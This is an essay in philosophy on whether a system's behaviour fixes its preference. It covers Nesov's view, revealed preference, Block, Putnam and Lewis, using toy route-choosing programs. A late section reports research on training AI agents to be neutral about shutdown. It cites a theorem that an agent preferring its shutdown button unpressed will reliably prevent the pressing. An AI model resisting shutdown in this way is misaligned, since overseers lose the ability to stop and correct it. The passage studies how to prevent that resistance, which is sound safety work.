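# Preference as fixed by what a system does

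## The claim that behaviour fixes preference

Decision theory, economics and moral philosophy all use preferences. An agent ranks some options above others, and the ranking helps us explain what the agent does or judge whether it did well. A prior question is what makes it true that an agent has one preference and not another. Possible answers include the agent's feelings, its reports about itself, the make-up of its brain or circuits, and its choices.

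Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, argued in discussions in 2009 and 2010 that a system's behaviour determines its preference. He counted the steps of thought or computation inside the system as behaviour, along with its outputs. The atoms or code that carry out those steps make no difference. This sounds much like an older doctrine in economics, that people prefer whatever they choose, but it differs in allowing a system to act against the preference that its behaviour fixes, which looks paradoxical at first.

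### Terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". They are comparative because they evaluate one item relative to another, whereas calling something "good" evaluates it alone. They are subjective because they belong to an agent, who can prefer X to Y without X being better in any impersonal sense.

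Nesov's notion is broader. Preference in his sense is whatever about a system settles which of its possible courses of action are better or worse by its own standard. The wiki at LessWrong, in an early wording of its entry on the term, ran along similar lines and equated preference with the sum total of an agent's goals and dispositions, more than with any single one of them. (Nesov appears among the editors of LessWrong's *Preference*, the same entry in its later form.)

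For one kind of agent the early wording was more exact. An expected-utility maximiser has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better, and a prior P, the probabilities it starts from before any evidence comes in. It scores an action a by summing over the possible outcomes o,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

and takes the action with the highest score. The preference of such an agent consists of the prior and the utility function together. Including the prior may seem odd, since a probability is a belief and people usually keep beliefs apart from wants. But the ranking of actions needs both. Suppose two agents each give 10 to staying dry with free hands, 8 to carrying an umbrella whatever the weather, and 0 to getting soaked. If one of them puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent, going without the umbrella scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and beats the umbrella's 8.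 If the other puts it at 50 per cent, going without scores 5 and loses. Their utility functions are identical and their rankings are opposite.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *Three kinds of preference* that economists usually start from an agent's preferences and work back to its utilities. They treat the principle that a rational agent prefers whatever has the higher expected utility as an implicit definition of those utilities.

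A choice is the option a system takes on one occasion. A strategy is the complete rule that gives the system's output for every possible history of inputs, including histories that never occur. In chess, a choice is a single move, while a strategy would list a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent could make. A program is a set of instructions from which a machine computes its outputs. Different programs can have the same strategy. For example, one program can double a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by two, and both give the same answers. A strategy also differs from a preference, because it specifies what the system would do but not whether something else would have been better by the system's own standard.

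### Preference defined by choice

The older doctrine goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. Economists before him had largely assumed that people act in pursuit of pleasure, and that their decisions depend on how much pleasure they expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure these amounts accurately, so social scientists should use only the order in which people rank things. In 1934, Hicks and Allen went further and sought to remove quantities of utility from economics altogether, though the rankings they kept were still mental evaluations. Meanwhile, psychologists were trying to replace mental concepts with behavioural criteria. Samuelson did this for preference in 1938, when he proposed to "start anew … dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and define preference by choice, without referring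 to mental states.

Defining preference by choice gave economists a notion of preference based on something they could observe. Schwarz sets out the construction in *Objects of revealed preference*. It starts from what an agent would pick from any range of goods, and the agent counts as preferring X to Y if it would pick X when Y was also available. If these dispositions meet certain formal constraints, some utility function represents them, giving X a higher number than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y. A person who would take tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea breaks the constraints, because no three numbers satisfy u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(cocoa) > u(tea). On Samuelson's definition, an agent that takes X over Y thereby prefers X, so it cannot choose against its preferences. Most economists did not fully accept his view, partly because choices alone seem to leave too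 much out, and he may have changed his own mind later. Definitions of this kind are still in use. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), a paper on training AI agents to be neutral about when they get shut down, uses "preference" in an expressly behavioural sense.

### Nesov's statement of the view

Nesov wanted a notion of preference for a different purpose, the design of what LessWrong's contributors called Friendly AI, an artificial intelligence that would act well by humanity even if it became far more capable than people. In March 2010 an anonymous contributor posted *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, which attempted to split that problem into smaller ones and led to a long argument in the comments. One commenter, rwallace, thought the real difficulty was getting machines to understand what people mean by their imprecise instructions. Nesov thought such understanding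 was neither sufficient nor necessary, since a machine might understand perfectly what people want and still do something else. In his view, the machine has to share people's preference, and the designer's task is to transfer that preference to it intact.

Nesov compared this to translating programs. A programmer can translate a program into another machine language and be sure that the new version does exactly what the old one did, without knowing what the program does. Human preference might be transferred to a machine in the same way, without anyone having to understand it first. rwallace objected that engineers test a compiler on a series of harder and harder programs before they trust it with a complex one. Nesov replied that small tests are enough for simple, well-specified languages. The analogy can stand whoever is right about testing, since it was meant to illustrate how two systems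 can be exactly the same in some respect even if nobody fully understands either. Nesov himself conceded that an analogy could not justify the conclusion about preference. There is a settled account of what a translation must preserve in a program, but there is not yet one for preferences.

Nesov looked for preference in what the system does. He wrote in the same thread that goals can't come "from the outside" and that "goals are what system does". rwallace objected that goals always ultimately come from outside, from evolution for organisms and from human builders for machines. Nesov agreed that this was true of a system's initial construction, but added that the system afterwards behaves according to its construction. The two positions are compatible, because evolution may have caused a mouse to have its preference while facts about the mouse determine what that preference is.

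Another commenter, andreas, found the sorer point. People often do things that don't further their goals, so in what sense are their goals what they do? Nesov's reply is only a few lines long, and it contains the whole view:

1. A system's behaviour determines its preference.
2. Behaviour includes the processes inside the system, and not its outputs alone.
3. The implementation, meaning the particular code or atoms that produce the behaviour, makes no difference.

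Nesov made the three claims in a forum reply, which is a thin basis for a doctrine. He had been working on the problem for about a year and was explaining his ideas in a series on his blog, with posts such as "Preference is resilient and thorough" and "Friendly AI: a vector for human preference". But in the thread he called his definition of human preference fuzzy, and said that formalising it was the still unreached goal of the whole inquiry. Any exact version of the three claims is therefore partly a reconstruction.

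Much depends on the word "determines". B determines P when two systems alike in B must be alike in P. The three sides of a triangle determine its area in this sense, since no two triangles with the same sides differ in area. Yet an area isn't a side, and triangles with different sides can have equal areas. Write Beh(s) for the behaviour of a system s and Pref(s) for its preference. The claim is then that

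if Beh(s) = Beh(t), then Pref(s) = Pref(t),

or, what comes to the same thing, that some function f takes each behaviour to a preference, so that Pref(s) = f(Beh(s)). This leaves open what f is. Samuelson's definition supplies one: look at the outputs, and rank whatever the system would choose above whatever it would pass over. Nesov committed himself to there being an f and did not specify it.

Counting internal processes as behaviour lets f depend on more than outputs. The two doubling programs return the same answers, so a definition based only on outputs must treat them alike. But one adds where the other multiplies, so if internal steps count, their behaviour differs, and in principle their preferences could too. Disregarding the implementation limits what f can depend on. If a chip runs the adding program and a clerk then works through the same additions on paper, any preference that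 belongs to the program must be the same in both cases. The view therefore needs a clear boundary between internal processes and mere implementation, and it is not obvious where that boundary lies.

### Acting against one's own preference

Nesov added in his reply to andreas that a system's actions are "of course" not optimal by its own preference. Elsewhere in the thread, he remarked that even a superintelligence could not take only the most preferable actions. An action is not optimal in this sense if the system could have taken another that ranks higher in its own preference.

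The "of course" is easy to accept for people, who forget things and misjudge distances, but it seems to contradict the claim that behaviour determines preference. Suppose a system does X when it could have done Y. If what it does determines what it prefers, then it seems to prefer X to Y, or at least not to prefer Y to X. But if the system fell short in doing X, it did prefer Y to X. Samuelson's definition avoids the contradiction because under it nothing ever falls short. Nesov did not want to say that, so he has to reject the step from the action to the preference. He can do so by distinguishing the claim that behaviour as a whole determines a preference from the claim that each action displays it.

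A toy case makes the difficulty easier to see. A program chooses between two routes, each with two segments. It adds the lengths of the segments, keeps only the last two digits of each sum, and picks the route with the smaller result. Someone offers it a route of 60 + 50 km and another of 40 + 30 km. The sums are 110 and 70, of which the program keeps 10 and 70. Since 10 is the smaller number, it takes the route of 110 km, which is 40 km longer than the other. On plenty of other offers a user would notice nothing odd:

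| Route A (km) | Route B (km) | True lengths | Digits kept | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 30 | 40 + 30 | 50 and 70 | 50 and 70 | A, the shorter |
| 90 + 80 | 60 + 50 | 170 and 110 | 70 and 10 | B, the shorter |
| 90 + 90 | 40 + 30 | 180 and 70 | 80 and 70 | B, the shorter |
| 60 + 50 | 40 + 30 | 110 and 70 | 10 and 70 | A, the longer |

In the terms above, taking the 110 km route is a choice, and the rule that covers every possible pair of routes is the strategy. The example needs "preference" only in a thin sense, as a standard by which one route is better than another for this program. It doesn't depend on a fuller sense, which some readers will doubt applies to a program much simpler than the mice to which Nesov ascribed preferences.

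On Samuelson's definition, the program prefers the 110 km route to the 70 km one. Its choices across all offers reveal a ranking by the last two digits of the total length, and judged by that ranking it has never made a mistake. A driver who had used it for years on trips of under 100 km would more likely say that it prefers short routes and got a sum wrong. Both descriptions are compatible with every row of the table, though on the driver's description the choice in the last row is an error. On Nesov's view the internal steps count as well, and here anyone can inspect them: the program adds, keeps only the last two digits, and compares. It is still unclear whether the cut to two digits is a fault in how the program looks for the shorter route or part of what it is looking for.

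## What counts as behaviour

"Behaviour" can mean the actions a system actually takes, its whole strategy, or its strategy together with its internal processes, and the claim that behaviour determines preference changes with the meaning. A user who wanted to know whether the route program prefers short routes could log the routes it takes, which would show its actions. She could test it on every possible pair of routes, including pairs that no real trip would raise, which would show its whole strategy. To learn its internal processes as well, she could follow the steps by which it reaches each answer.

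Two more programs illustrate the differences. A full adder adds up the segments of each route and compares the complete totals. A rebate program also computes the totals, but then subtracts 100 for every full hundred kilometres and picks the route with the lower score. Given routes of 110 and 70 km, it scores them 10 and 70 and picks the longer one, as the two-digit program does. The rebate and two-digit programs agree on every possible offer, because subtracting the full hundreds leaves the last two digits.

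| Systems compared | Actions taken on trips under 100 km | Strategy | Strategy and internal processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adder and two-digit program | Same | Different | Different |
| Two-digit program and rebate program | Same | Same | Different |
| Two-digit program on a chip, and a clerk doing the same steps on paper | Same | Same | Same |

The claim that behaviour fixes preference becomes weaker and easier to defend as "behaviour" is defined more broadly. If the actions a system takes determine its preference, the full adder and the two-digit program have the same preference as long as neither ever gets a long trip. If its strategy determines its preference, those two can differ, but the two-digit program and the rebate program must have the same preference. Nesov's version commits him only to the last row, that the chip and the clerk have the same preference.

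### Actions taken

People make few choices in a lifetime compared with the number of rankings they suppose they have. Imagine that there were only twenty things a person might have or lack, such as a garden or a dog. They combine in 2²⁰ ways, a little over a million, which gives about 550 billion pairs of combinations to rank. Someone who makes a hundred deliberate choices a day for eighty years makes about 2.9 million choices. Even if no choice repeated an earlier one, those choices would cover roughly one pair in 190,000.

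Assuming consistency reduces the number of choices needed, since a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z needs no further choice to show that she prefers X to Z, but it still leaves too many for a lifetime. There are n! possible orders of n items (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each comparison gives one yes-or-no answer, so finding the right order can take at least log₂(n!) comparisons, however well they are chosen. For the million-odd combinations, this comes to about 19 million comparisons, or more than six lifetimes of choices. This excludes gambles, of which there are infinitely many. So two people could make all the same choices in their lives and still have different preferences about nearly everything they never had to decide.

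People's actual choices can also seem to conflict. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in a basket, but would have taken it if there had been another. Let n be taking nothing, a the apple she declined and b a second apple. She chooses n from {n, a} but a from {n, a, b}. If choosing an option means preferring it to everything else available, she prefers n to a and also a to n. That can't be right, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, philosophers usually define strict preference so that no one can prefer each of two things to the other. Her choice between n and a depends on what else is available, although a is the same apple both times.

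One natural reply is that taking the last apple and taking one of several are different options, and the guest ranks them differently. I think most people would accept this about the apple. Something similar is true of goods in general. In the encyclopedia's example, whether an agent prefers wood to bricks depends on whether she means to make a fire or build a shelter. But there has to be a limit on redescribing options. If any difference between two menus made their options different, no two choices could ever conflict, and any series of actions would fit some preference. To say that the number of apples matters and the colour of the basket doesn't, an observer has to know something about what the guest cares about, and her actions at two dinners aren't enough to show this.

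### The whole strategy

A guest's strategy covers what she would do in other situations as well as what she does on the evening itself. Suppose one guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, and another leaves it because she expects it to be bruised. They act alike, but if someone cut the apple open and showed that it was sound, the cautious guest would take it and the polite one would still leave it. This difference is part of their strategies even if nobody carries out the test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes behavioural dispositions in much this form, as a possibly infinite list of conditionals, each stating what the system would output given a certain input.

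Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised what Block thinks was probably the most influential objection to analysing the mind in terms of such dispositions. Someone who wants an ice-cream cone will be disposed to grasp one only if she knows what it is, doesn't suspect a joke involving axle grease, and doesn't mind owing a favour in return. What a desire leads a person to do depends on her other mental states, so a single desire can't be matched to dispositions of its own. The objection has less force against Nesov, whose notion of preference includes an agent's prior as well as its utility function, and so already covers much of what Chisholm and Geach say the behaviourist left out. But two different combinations of beliefs and desires might still produce the same strategy.

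In *Brains and Behavior*, Hilary Putnam (1965) argued against logical behaviourism, the doctrine that all talk about mental events translates into talk about actual or potential overt behaviour. He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone does, but who for ideological reasons have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. They may admit in pleasant voices that they are in pain, and they say that keeping calm takes a great effort of will. After millions of years, their children are born speaking the language and sharing the creed, so nobody in the community ever shows an untrained response to pain.

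Then one adult gives up the creed and starts to wince, though he reports that his pains are no more intense than before. According to Putnam, a behaviourist would have to say that it is proper to ascribe pain to the whole species only because this one convert exists. Putnam thought that was absurd. In his view, pains normally cause wincing, as a virus causes the symptoms of polio. When doctors found the virus, they concluded that some patients with every symptom had not had polio, and they did not change the meaning of the word by doing so.

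The super-spartans' strategy still reveals their pain, since they sometimes report it. Block summarises a stronger case of Putnam's, the "super-super-spartans", perfect actors who have pain but lack all the dispositions that behaviourists associate with it. No input would make them show their pain, and their strategy could be the same as that of people who feel none.

It is less clear how much this matters for preference than for pain. The perfect actors would rather suffer in silence than break their code, and everything they do fits that ranking. A strategy might therefore fix what they prefer all things considered without revealing a dislike that their code outweighs. Someone who only wanted to predict what the actors do could ignore that dislike, but a surgeon would have reason to care about it. The actors might much rather have an operation with an anaesthetic that nobody knew about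 than without one, and no question or offer would ever get them to show it.

Block points out that perfect actors show that no behavioural disposition is necessary for having a mental state, and that pain behaviour is not sufficient for pain, since someone could pretend to be in pain without feeling any. Intelligence seems different, because a system that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would seem to need intelligence to do it.

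Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored every possible conversation of, say, one hour in which one party gives sensible replies. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. But the machine only looks up lines, and whatever thinking went into them was the programmers'. Block concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it processes information internally, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

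No one could build the machine. Even if the judge had only a thousand possible remarks at each of ten turns, there would be 10³⁰ sequences to store. But the machine only has to be possible in principle, because the argument is about what intelligence is. A better objection is that the machine's strategy isn't quite a person's, since a person could go on talking after an hour. A longer table would answer this objection for any system with a limited lifespan.

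The table could also hold the responses of Sen's guest to every dinner she might attend. The machine would then leave the last apple but take one from a fuller basket. If strategy determines preference, the machine has her preference too, including her regard for good manners, although nothing in it compares one option with another. Many people will find this hard to believe. But Block's verdict is about intelligence, by which he means something like the possession of thought or reason. Someone who holds that strategy determines preference could accept that the table doesn't think and still insist that it has a preference, in the thin sense in which the route program has one. So I don't think the table refutes this view. It shows that the guest and the machine differ in a way that their strategy leaves out, and a defender of the view still has to explain why that difference is irrelevant.

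### Internal processes

Nesov strongly suspected that defining an agent's preference takes more than its strategy, and that we may have to look at how an agent such as a human works on the inside. He described the strategy as the normal form of a program, meaning roughly what remains when we treat all programs with the same outputs as one, as 2/4 and 3/6 both reduce to 1/2. We would need the internal processes to find out which preference the agent has, but once we have it, he added, we can state it in terms of strategies alone and forget how anything computes them.

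He also had a practical reason. We are given an agent as a program's code or a person's brain, not as a strategy. Working out the complete strategy from that may be hard, and it may be pointless if the code already contains what we need.

Nesov gave no worked case to support this suspicion, but the route programs can serve as one. Suppose the two-digit program loses the hundreds because it has room for only two digits, so the number 110 never appears in its working. The rebate program does arrive at the true lengths, 110 and 70, but then reduces the figure for the longer route and takes that route. An observer who followed these steps could reasonably describe the two-digit program as looking for a short route without enough room for the sum. It would be much stranger to describe the rebate program that way. The steps don't prove either description, but they give the observer some ground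 for ascribing different preferences to the two programs. If only strategies counted, the observer could not ascribe different preferences to them.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier cases. The perfect actor has to suppress something, while a person who feels nothing does not. The guest considers her host, while the machine looks up a line. On Nesov's view, the two members of each pair may differ in preference even though their outputs never differ.

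Block's psychologism makes intelligence depend on how a system processes information, but it doesn't require all intelligent systems to process it in the same way. He imagines that we meet Martians whom we can't tell from humans by their behaviour. We trade with them and enjoy their films, and then psychologists on both sides discover that the two species work very differently inside. One might draw inferences directly in sentences of its spoken language, for example, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians weren't intelligent, since only some differences in processing matter to intelligence. Nesov can say the same about preference, because his claim allows systems with different internal processes to have the same preference.

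Calling all this "behaviour" uses the word more broadly than behaviourists did. They used it for what an outsider can observe, as opposed to what goes on in the head. Nesov's view is closer to functionalism, which Block describes as the view that mental states can be defined by their causal roles. How much Nesov's view still excludes depends on which internal differences we may ignore.

### Economists who want only choices

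In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2005) argued that evidence about choices can refute standard economic models but evidence about the brain can't, because the models make no assumptions about the brain. They were responding to researchers who hoped to use findings about the brain to overturn these models. According to a later blog post, *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), they allowed that psychological and neurological research could help economists.

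This seems right for many of the questions economists ask. To forecast how a tax will change sugar sales, an economist needs to know what people would buy at various prices. Two theories that predict the same purchases in every circumstance, and differ only about what goes through buyers' minds, will give the same forecast, so choosing between them would be wasted effort for this purpose.

In *Mentalism Versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List reject behaviourism, which they define as the view that preferences and beliefs are nothing but constructs that re-describe what people do. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, on a par with the unobservable things in other sciences, such as electrons. Physicists infer electrons from instrument readings, yet an electron isn't an abbreviation for a set of readings. Similarly,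 an economist can take all her evidence from choices and still hold that it is evidence of something other than choices. Dietrich and List also reject the opposite extreme, which is to explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states. Their position is similar to Nesov's, which also looks behind the outputs but not as far as the physical tissue.

Burkhard Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics doesn't rely on choices alone, because its theory has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal. Choices themselves may also involve more psychology than they appear to. Block remarks elsewhere that our ordinary descriptions of behaviour are full of assumptions about the mind. In his example, a series of movements that counts as throwing when it has one mental cause might be a dance to shake off ants when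 it has another. Whether a raised hand at an auction is a bid or a stretch also depends on its mental cause, so an economist who records it as a bid has already assumed something about that cause.

*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to Dietrich and List, raises a difficulty for the mentalists too. It denies that the two camps are sharply distinct, and argues that functionalist hypotheses collapse into hypotheses about input-output dispositions. If every hypothesis about internal processes did so, Nesov would gain nothing by adding them to the strategy. Vague hypotheses do collapse in this way. For example, saying only that the guest has some inner state that makes her leave last apples and take others just redescribes her strategy. But the claim that the rebate program works out the number 110 before choosing is more specific, and it is false of the two-digit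 program, which has the same dispositions. So a hypothesis seems to avoid the collapse as long as it specifies something definite about the steps between input and output.

The dispute is unresolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a psychological reading of preference now appears to dominate in economics and psychology, but that philosophers still argue over whether economists mean the everyday mental notion or a separate theoretical one.

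### A behavioural definition for AI agents

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley (2025) aims to train AI agents that won't resist being shut down. He defines preference by what an agent would do, and so by its strategy, without referring to any internal process. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y, meaning that it would choose X every time it was offered the two. It lacks a preference between them if it would choose stochastically, taking X on some occasions and Y on others.

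Thornley and his co-authors use the same definition in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* and explain why. They recognise that one might also take a preference for X to involve feeling happier at the prospect of X, representing X as more rewarding, or judging X to be better. But in dealing with shutdown they are mostly interested in what agents do, and they use "preference" as shorthand for that.

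The definition also gives trainers a target. A trajectory is the course of an agent's existence up to shutdown. The proposal is that agents should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, which make them useful, and none between trajectories of different lengths. On the behavioural definition, lacking a preference means choosing at random, which trainers can reward, whereas nobody knows how to check whether an agent feels indifferent about when it ends. Trainers give the agent less reward for lengths it has already chosen often, and they keep it from observing its earlier choices so that it can't just alternate.

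In the experiments, simple agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed the end of the run. The measure of neutrality about run length was the entropy of the agent's choices, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, one that picks the longer nine times in ten scores about 0.47, and one that always picks the same length scores 0. The trained agents learned to vary the length while still collecting coins effectively. Concluding that an advanced agent would never resist shutdown requires further assumptions about how it chooses under uncertainty, but measuring neutrality requires no theory of what goes on inside the agent.

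The co-authors also give a weaker reason, which is that the definition fits how we talk about people. They say we'd describe someone who picks X every time as preferring it, and someone who picks it 60 per cent of the time as lacking a preference. But a person might pick coffee on 60 per cent of mornings because she wants coffee on those mornings and tea on the others. Thornley doesn't need this reason, because in his own paper he treats "preference" as a technical term and takes no view on whether preference in the ordinary sense is no more than behaviour.

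Sen's guest is a problem for such a definition but doesn't refute it. When she can take only an apple or nothing, she always takes nothing, so by the definition she prefers taking nothing to taking the apple. We can infer that she would also leave the apple when there were others in the basket only if we assume that preferences stay the same from menu to menu. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists this assumption as the first of six behind a 2024 theorem of Thornley's. According to the theorem, an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed. The theorem would not apply to an agent whose preferences shifted with the menu, as the guest's seem to.

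The definition is sensible for Thornley's purpose. A dislike of shutdown that didn't affect any choice in any situation would do no harm. A dislike that showed only in a situation nobody had tested would already count as a preference under his definition, though it would still have to be detected. The definition would suit Nesov's purpose less well. A machine that adopts a person's preference shouldn't also adopt the person's mistakes, but under Thornley's definition someone who makes the same mistake every time prefers to make it.

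## Which differences of implementation are disregarded

Nesov held that implementation makes no difference to preference, but he did not say exactly which differences between systems are differences of implementation. A chip and a clerk who carry out the same additions seem to differ only in that way. A program and a table of its answers are a harder case. To make the claim exact, write p ~ q when two programs, p and q, differ in nothing but their implementation. The claim is then that

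if p ~ q, then Pref(p) = Pref(q).

This is an invariance condition, which requires programs related by ~ to have the same preference. The relation must be an equivalence: p ~ p for every program p, if p ~ q then q ~ p, and if p ~ q and q ~ r then p ~ r. An equivalence sorts programs into classes, and the condition allows each class only one preference. This is a strong claim if the classes are large, but an empty one if each class contains a single program, because it then only requires each program to have the same preference as itself.

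### Three equivalences

The loosest candidate for ~ is sameness of strategy. If p(h) is the output of p after the history of inputs h, then

p ~ q if and only if p(h) = q(h) for every h.

Under this condition, the two-digit program and the rebate program must have the same preference, and Block's table machine has the preferences of anyone whose responses it stores. If Nesov was right to suspect that a strategy is not enough to define a preference, the condition assigns the same preference to systems whose preferences differ.

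Sameness of code is the strictest candidate. Suppose a programmer renames a variable from "total" to "sum" and changes nothing else. The text is now different, so the condition permits the old and new versions to have different preferences, though it doesn't imply that they do. Yet a variable's name is clearly a mere detail of implementation.

Between these lies sameness of internal steps at a stated level of description. A level of description is a vocabulary for what goes on in a system, which includes some details and leaves out others. At one level, the two-digit program adds lengths, keeps two digits and compares. At a lower level it moves digits between a processor's registers, and lower still it is a pattern of voltages. Write T_L(p, h) for the steps that p goes through after the inputs h, as described at level L. Then

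p ~ q at level L if and only if T_L(p, h) = T_L(q, h) for every h.

If every level includes at least the inputs and outputs, programs that are equivalent at any level have the same strategy. If a level includes nothing else, all programs with the same strategy are equivalent at that level. At a level that also includes variable names, programs are equivalent only if their code is nearly the same. The view therefore needs a level with enough detail to distinguish the two-digit program from the rebate program, but not so much that a variable's name can affect whether programs are equivalent.

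### Four pairs

The first case compares the two-digit program with a lookup table that has the same outputs. If each segment is a whole number of kilometres from 1 to 100, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, possible offers. At one bit per answer, the table takes up 12.5 megabytes, so unlike Block's machine it would be easy to build. The table has the program's strategy over this range but never adds anything, so the two differ at any level of description that mentions addition.

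The table for the rebate program would be identical. If the two programs have different preferences, the table must differ in preference from at least one of them, even though it has the same strategy as both.

The same program can produce different strategies on two processors. Suppose the full adder is programmed to add the lengths and compare the totals. One processor can hold totals up to 65,535, while an older one can hold only numbers up to 255 and starts again from 0 when a sum exceeds that. Each is offered a route of 150 + 120 km and another of 60 + 50 km. The newer processor compares 270 with 110 and takes the second route. The older one gets 270 − 256 = 14, compares 14 with 110, and takes the first. At the level of the code, the older processor failed to add, although its circuits did exactly what they do with large numbers. The choice of processor is therefore mere implementation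 only when both processors carry out the steps at the chosen level.

Compilation is a harder case. A compiler translates a program from the language it is written in into instructions for a processor. A simple compiler turns each addition into several smaller instructions, and an observer who groups these together can still find the original steps. An optimising compiler may not preserve those steps. The rules of the programming language C, for example, allow a compiler to reorder, merge or delete steps as long as the program's visible results stay the same. Such rules would allow a sufficiently advanced compiler to turn the rebate program into the two-digit program.

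The claim that compilation never changes a preference is therefore inconsistent with the claim that these two programs differ in preference. If Nesov's suspicion about strategies is right, the claim about compilation must be dropped or limited to compilers that preserve the steps at the chosen level. This affects his comparison between transferring human preference to a machine and translating a program, because a translation that preserved only a person's outputs would keep her mistakes and could lose the steps that show they were mistakes. His proposal survives because he wanted to work out the preference from the person first and then transfer the result, but the steps must still be there when someone works out the preference.

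The last pair is a brain and an exact emulation of it, meaning a program that reproduces the brain's workings. An emulation can only be exact at some level. One that is exact at the level of neurons reproduces which cells fire and when, but not the movement of every molecule. Under the condition, this emulation has the same preference as the brain, provided the chosen level is no finer than neurons. If preference depended on something finer, two systems whose cells all fired identically could still have different preferences.

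### Functionalism about preference

Philosophers have long argued that creatures of different make-up can share a mental state, an idea they call multiple realisability. In *Rational Causes*, a doctoral thesis on the concept of preference in the social sciences, Till Grüne points out that people say horses, like humans, want to escape a fire, and that frogs want to satisfy their hunger. If each wish were identical to one kind of brain state, a horse and a human with different brains could not both want to escape.

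David Papineau found multiple realisability hard to believe. He argued that if many different physical states lead from the same stimulus to the same response, that is a coincidence in need of explanation. Grüne replies that it is no coincidence, because we grouped those states together for producing that response. This seems right. It is no coincidence that spring traps and glue traps both catch mice, since that is why we call them both mousetraps. The reply doesn't explain why several such mechanisms exist, but evolution and engineering often can.

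Functionalists turn this into a definition. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), David Lewis takes the name of a mental state to mean the state that occupies a certain causal role, defined by its typical causes and effects. Activity in neurons, currents on a silicon chip, or even the state of a huge assemblage of beer cans could occupy that role, and only science can discover which does. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis imagined a Martian who reacts to pain as we do but whose physical workings are quite different. He thought that a theory of pain should allow the Martian to be in pain. The invariance condition gives the same result for preference, if the Martian's internal steps match ours at the chosen level.

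The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known account of such levels in his book *Vision* (1982). His computational level covers what a system computes and why, his algorithmic level the steps and notation it uses, and his implementational level the hardware. A cash register, for example, adds prices (computational), may add them in decimal digits from right to left, carrying as needed (algorithmic), and may use gears or circuits (implementational). Nesov's view seems to need something like the algorithmic level. The computational level is unsuitable, partly because it includes the purpose of the computation, so anyone who described the two-digit program at that level as finding the shorter route would already have decided what it prefers. But choosing the algorithmic level still doesn't determine a single L, since adding two numbers is one step in some descriptions and a dozen in others.

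Lewis's article also describes a madman who is a problem for the invariance condition. When this man is in pain, he thinks about mathematics, snaps his fingers, and has no inclination to make the pain stop. Lewis held that the man is still in pain, because he is in the state that occupies the role of pain in most human beings.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extends the point to belief and desire through a comparison with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state in the 58C amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17. In a defective 58C, that state may not play its usual role, and nothing about that machine alone would justify reading the state as that number. Lewis thinks we should still read it that way, because that is what the state amounts to in 58Cs generally. Similarly, someone might desire fame even though the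 best interpretation of him in isolation would not include that desire.

On Lewis's approach, two systems can go through the same steps and have different preferences. Suppose one factory makes full adders, and one of them has a fault that makes it drop the hundreds. Another factory deliberately builds devices that compare route lengths by their last two digits. The faulty adder and one of these devices could go through the same steps. Lewis's approach lets us say that the faulty adder prefers short routes, because its kind does, and that the other device does not. The invariance condition requires them to have the same preference.

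Many users would probably side with Lewis about the adder. Lewis recognises an objection, though. Our mental states seem to belong to us, so it seems odd that what a man desires should depend on what causes what in other people. He calls his view a compromise between this thought and the thought that there can be exceptions, and he insists that exceptions must be rare. If it is unclear which kind a system belongs to, its desires may also be indeterminate. The draft paper *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that Lewis's recipe has a much worse result, which is that anyone can be interpreted as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. Nesov's remark that goals can't come "from the outside" conflicts with Lewis's view, since a factory's other products are outside the machine. The disagreement disappears for a system that is the only one of its kind, because Lewis agrees that only the facts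 about a unique being matter to what it desires.

### Preferences as programming properties

If a preference stays the same whatever mechanism implements it, it may seem to have no effects of its own. When a woman reaches for a glass of milk, her neurons fire and her muscles contract, and a complete physical account of the movement would not mention what she prefers. Grüne accepts that prior physical events determine every physical event, or at least its chances, and he denies that behaviour has two complete sets of causes, one physical and one mental. The obvious remaining options are that a preference is nothing but a physical property, which he rejects because of multiple realisability, or that it is a by-product of physical causes and has no effects.

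Grüne avoids both with a distinction from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. A property is causally efficacious if it produces an effect. It is causally relevant if its presence ensures, or makes more probable, that some efficacious property will be present to produce the effect. Jackson and Pettit call properties that are relevant in this way programming properties, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things will happen although the machinery brings them about. Grüne argues that preferences are programming properties. On his account, wanting to drink milk is having some physical property, possibly unknown, that under certain conditions makes one drink white liquids from suitable containers.

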